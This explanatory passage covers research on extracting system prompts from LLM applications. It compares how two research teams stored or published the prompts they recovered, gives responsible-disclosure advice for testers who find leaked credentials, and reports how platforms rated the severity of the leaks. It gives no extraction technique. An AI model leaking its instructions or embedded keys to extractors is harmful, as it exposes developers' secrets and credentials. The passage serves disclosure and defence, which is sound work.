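Researchers also disagree about what to do with the text they recover. Yang and colleagues had a legal expert supervise their measurements, stayed within the platforms' rate limits and stored the recovered prompts on restricted servers. They did not publish prompts from real applications word for word, and their policy was to delete the material after telling the developers and platforms. Zheng and colleagues posted extracted files online with their code. They argue that defenders need to know about attacks and that "prompt secrecy is not achievable with current technology". Their evidence does not fully support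 the second claim, since most of what they recovered was generic self-description.

A tester who finds a credential should report it without using it, because logging in with someone else's key could be unauthorised access even if the key appeared in a chat. The report should include the date, the product version if known, and enough of the conversation for the company to reproduce the leak.

Companies don't agree on how serious these leaks are. All six platforms acknowledged the reports from Yang and colleagues, but only Alibaba and Baidu assigned a severity, which was medium in both cases. Severity is hard to rate partly because the harm varies so much between applications, from a leaked instruction to be cheerful, which needs no response, to a leaked key, which needs replacing at once. Testers may therefore get a faster response if they report what an attacker could do with the leaked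 text, not just that the prompt leaked.

Individual developers can also act faster than platforms. When the researchers wrote their paper, some developers had already fixed their applications, but the platforms had not yet reported any fixes to the researchers.
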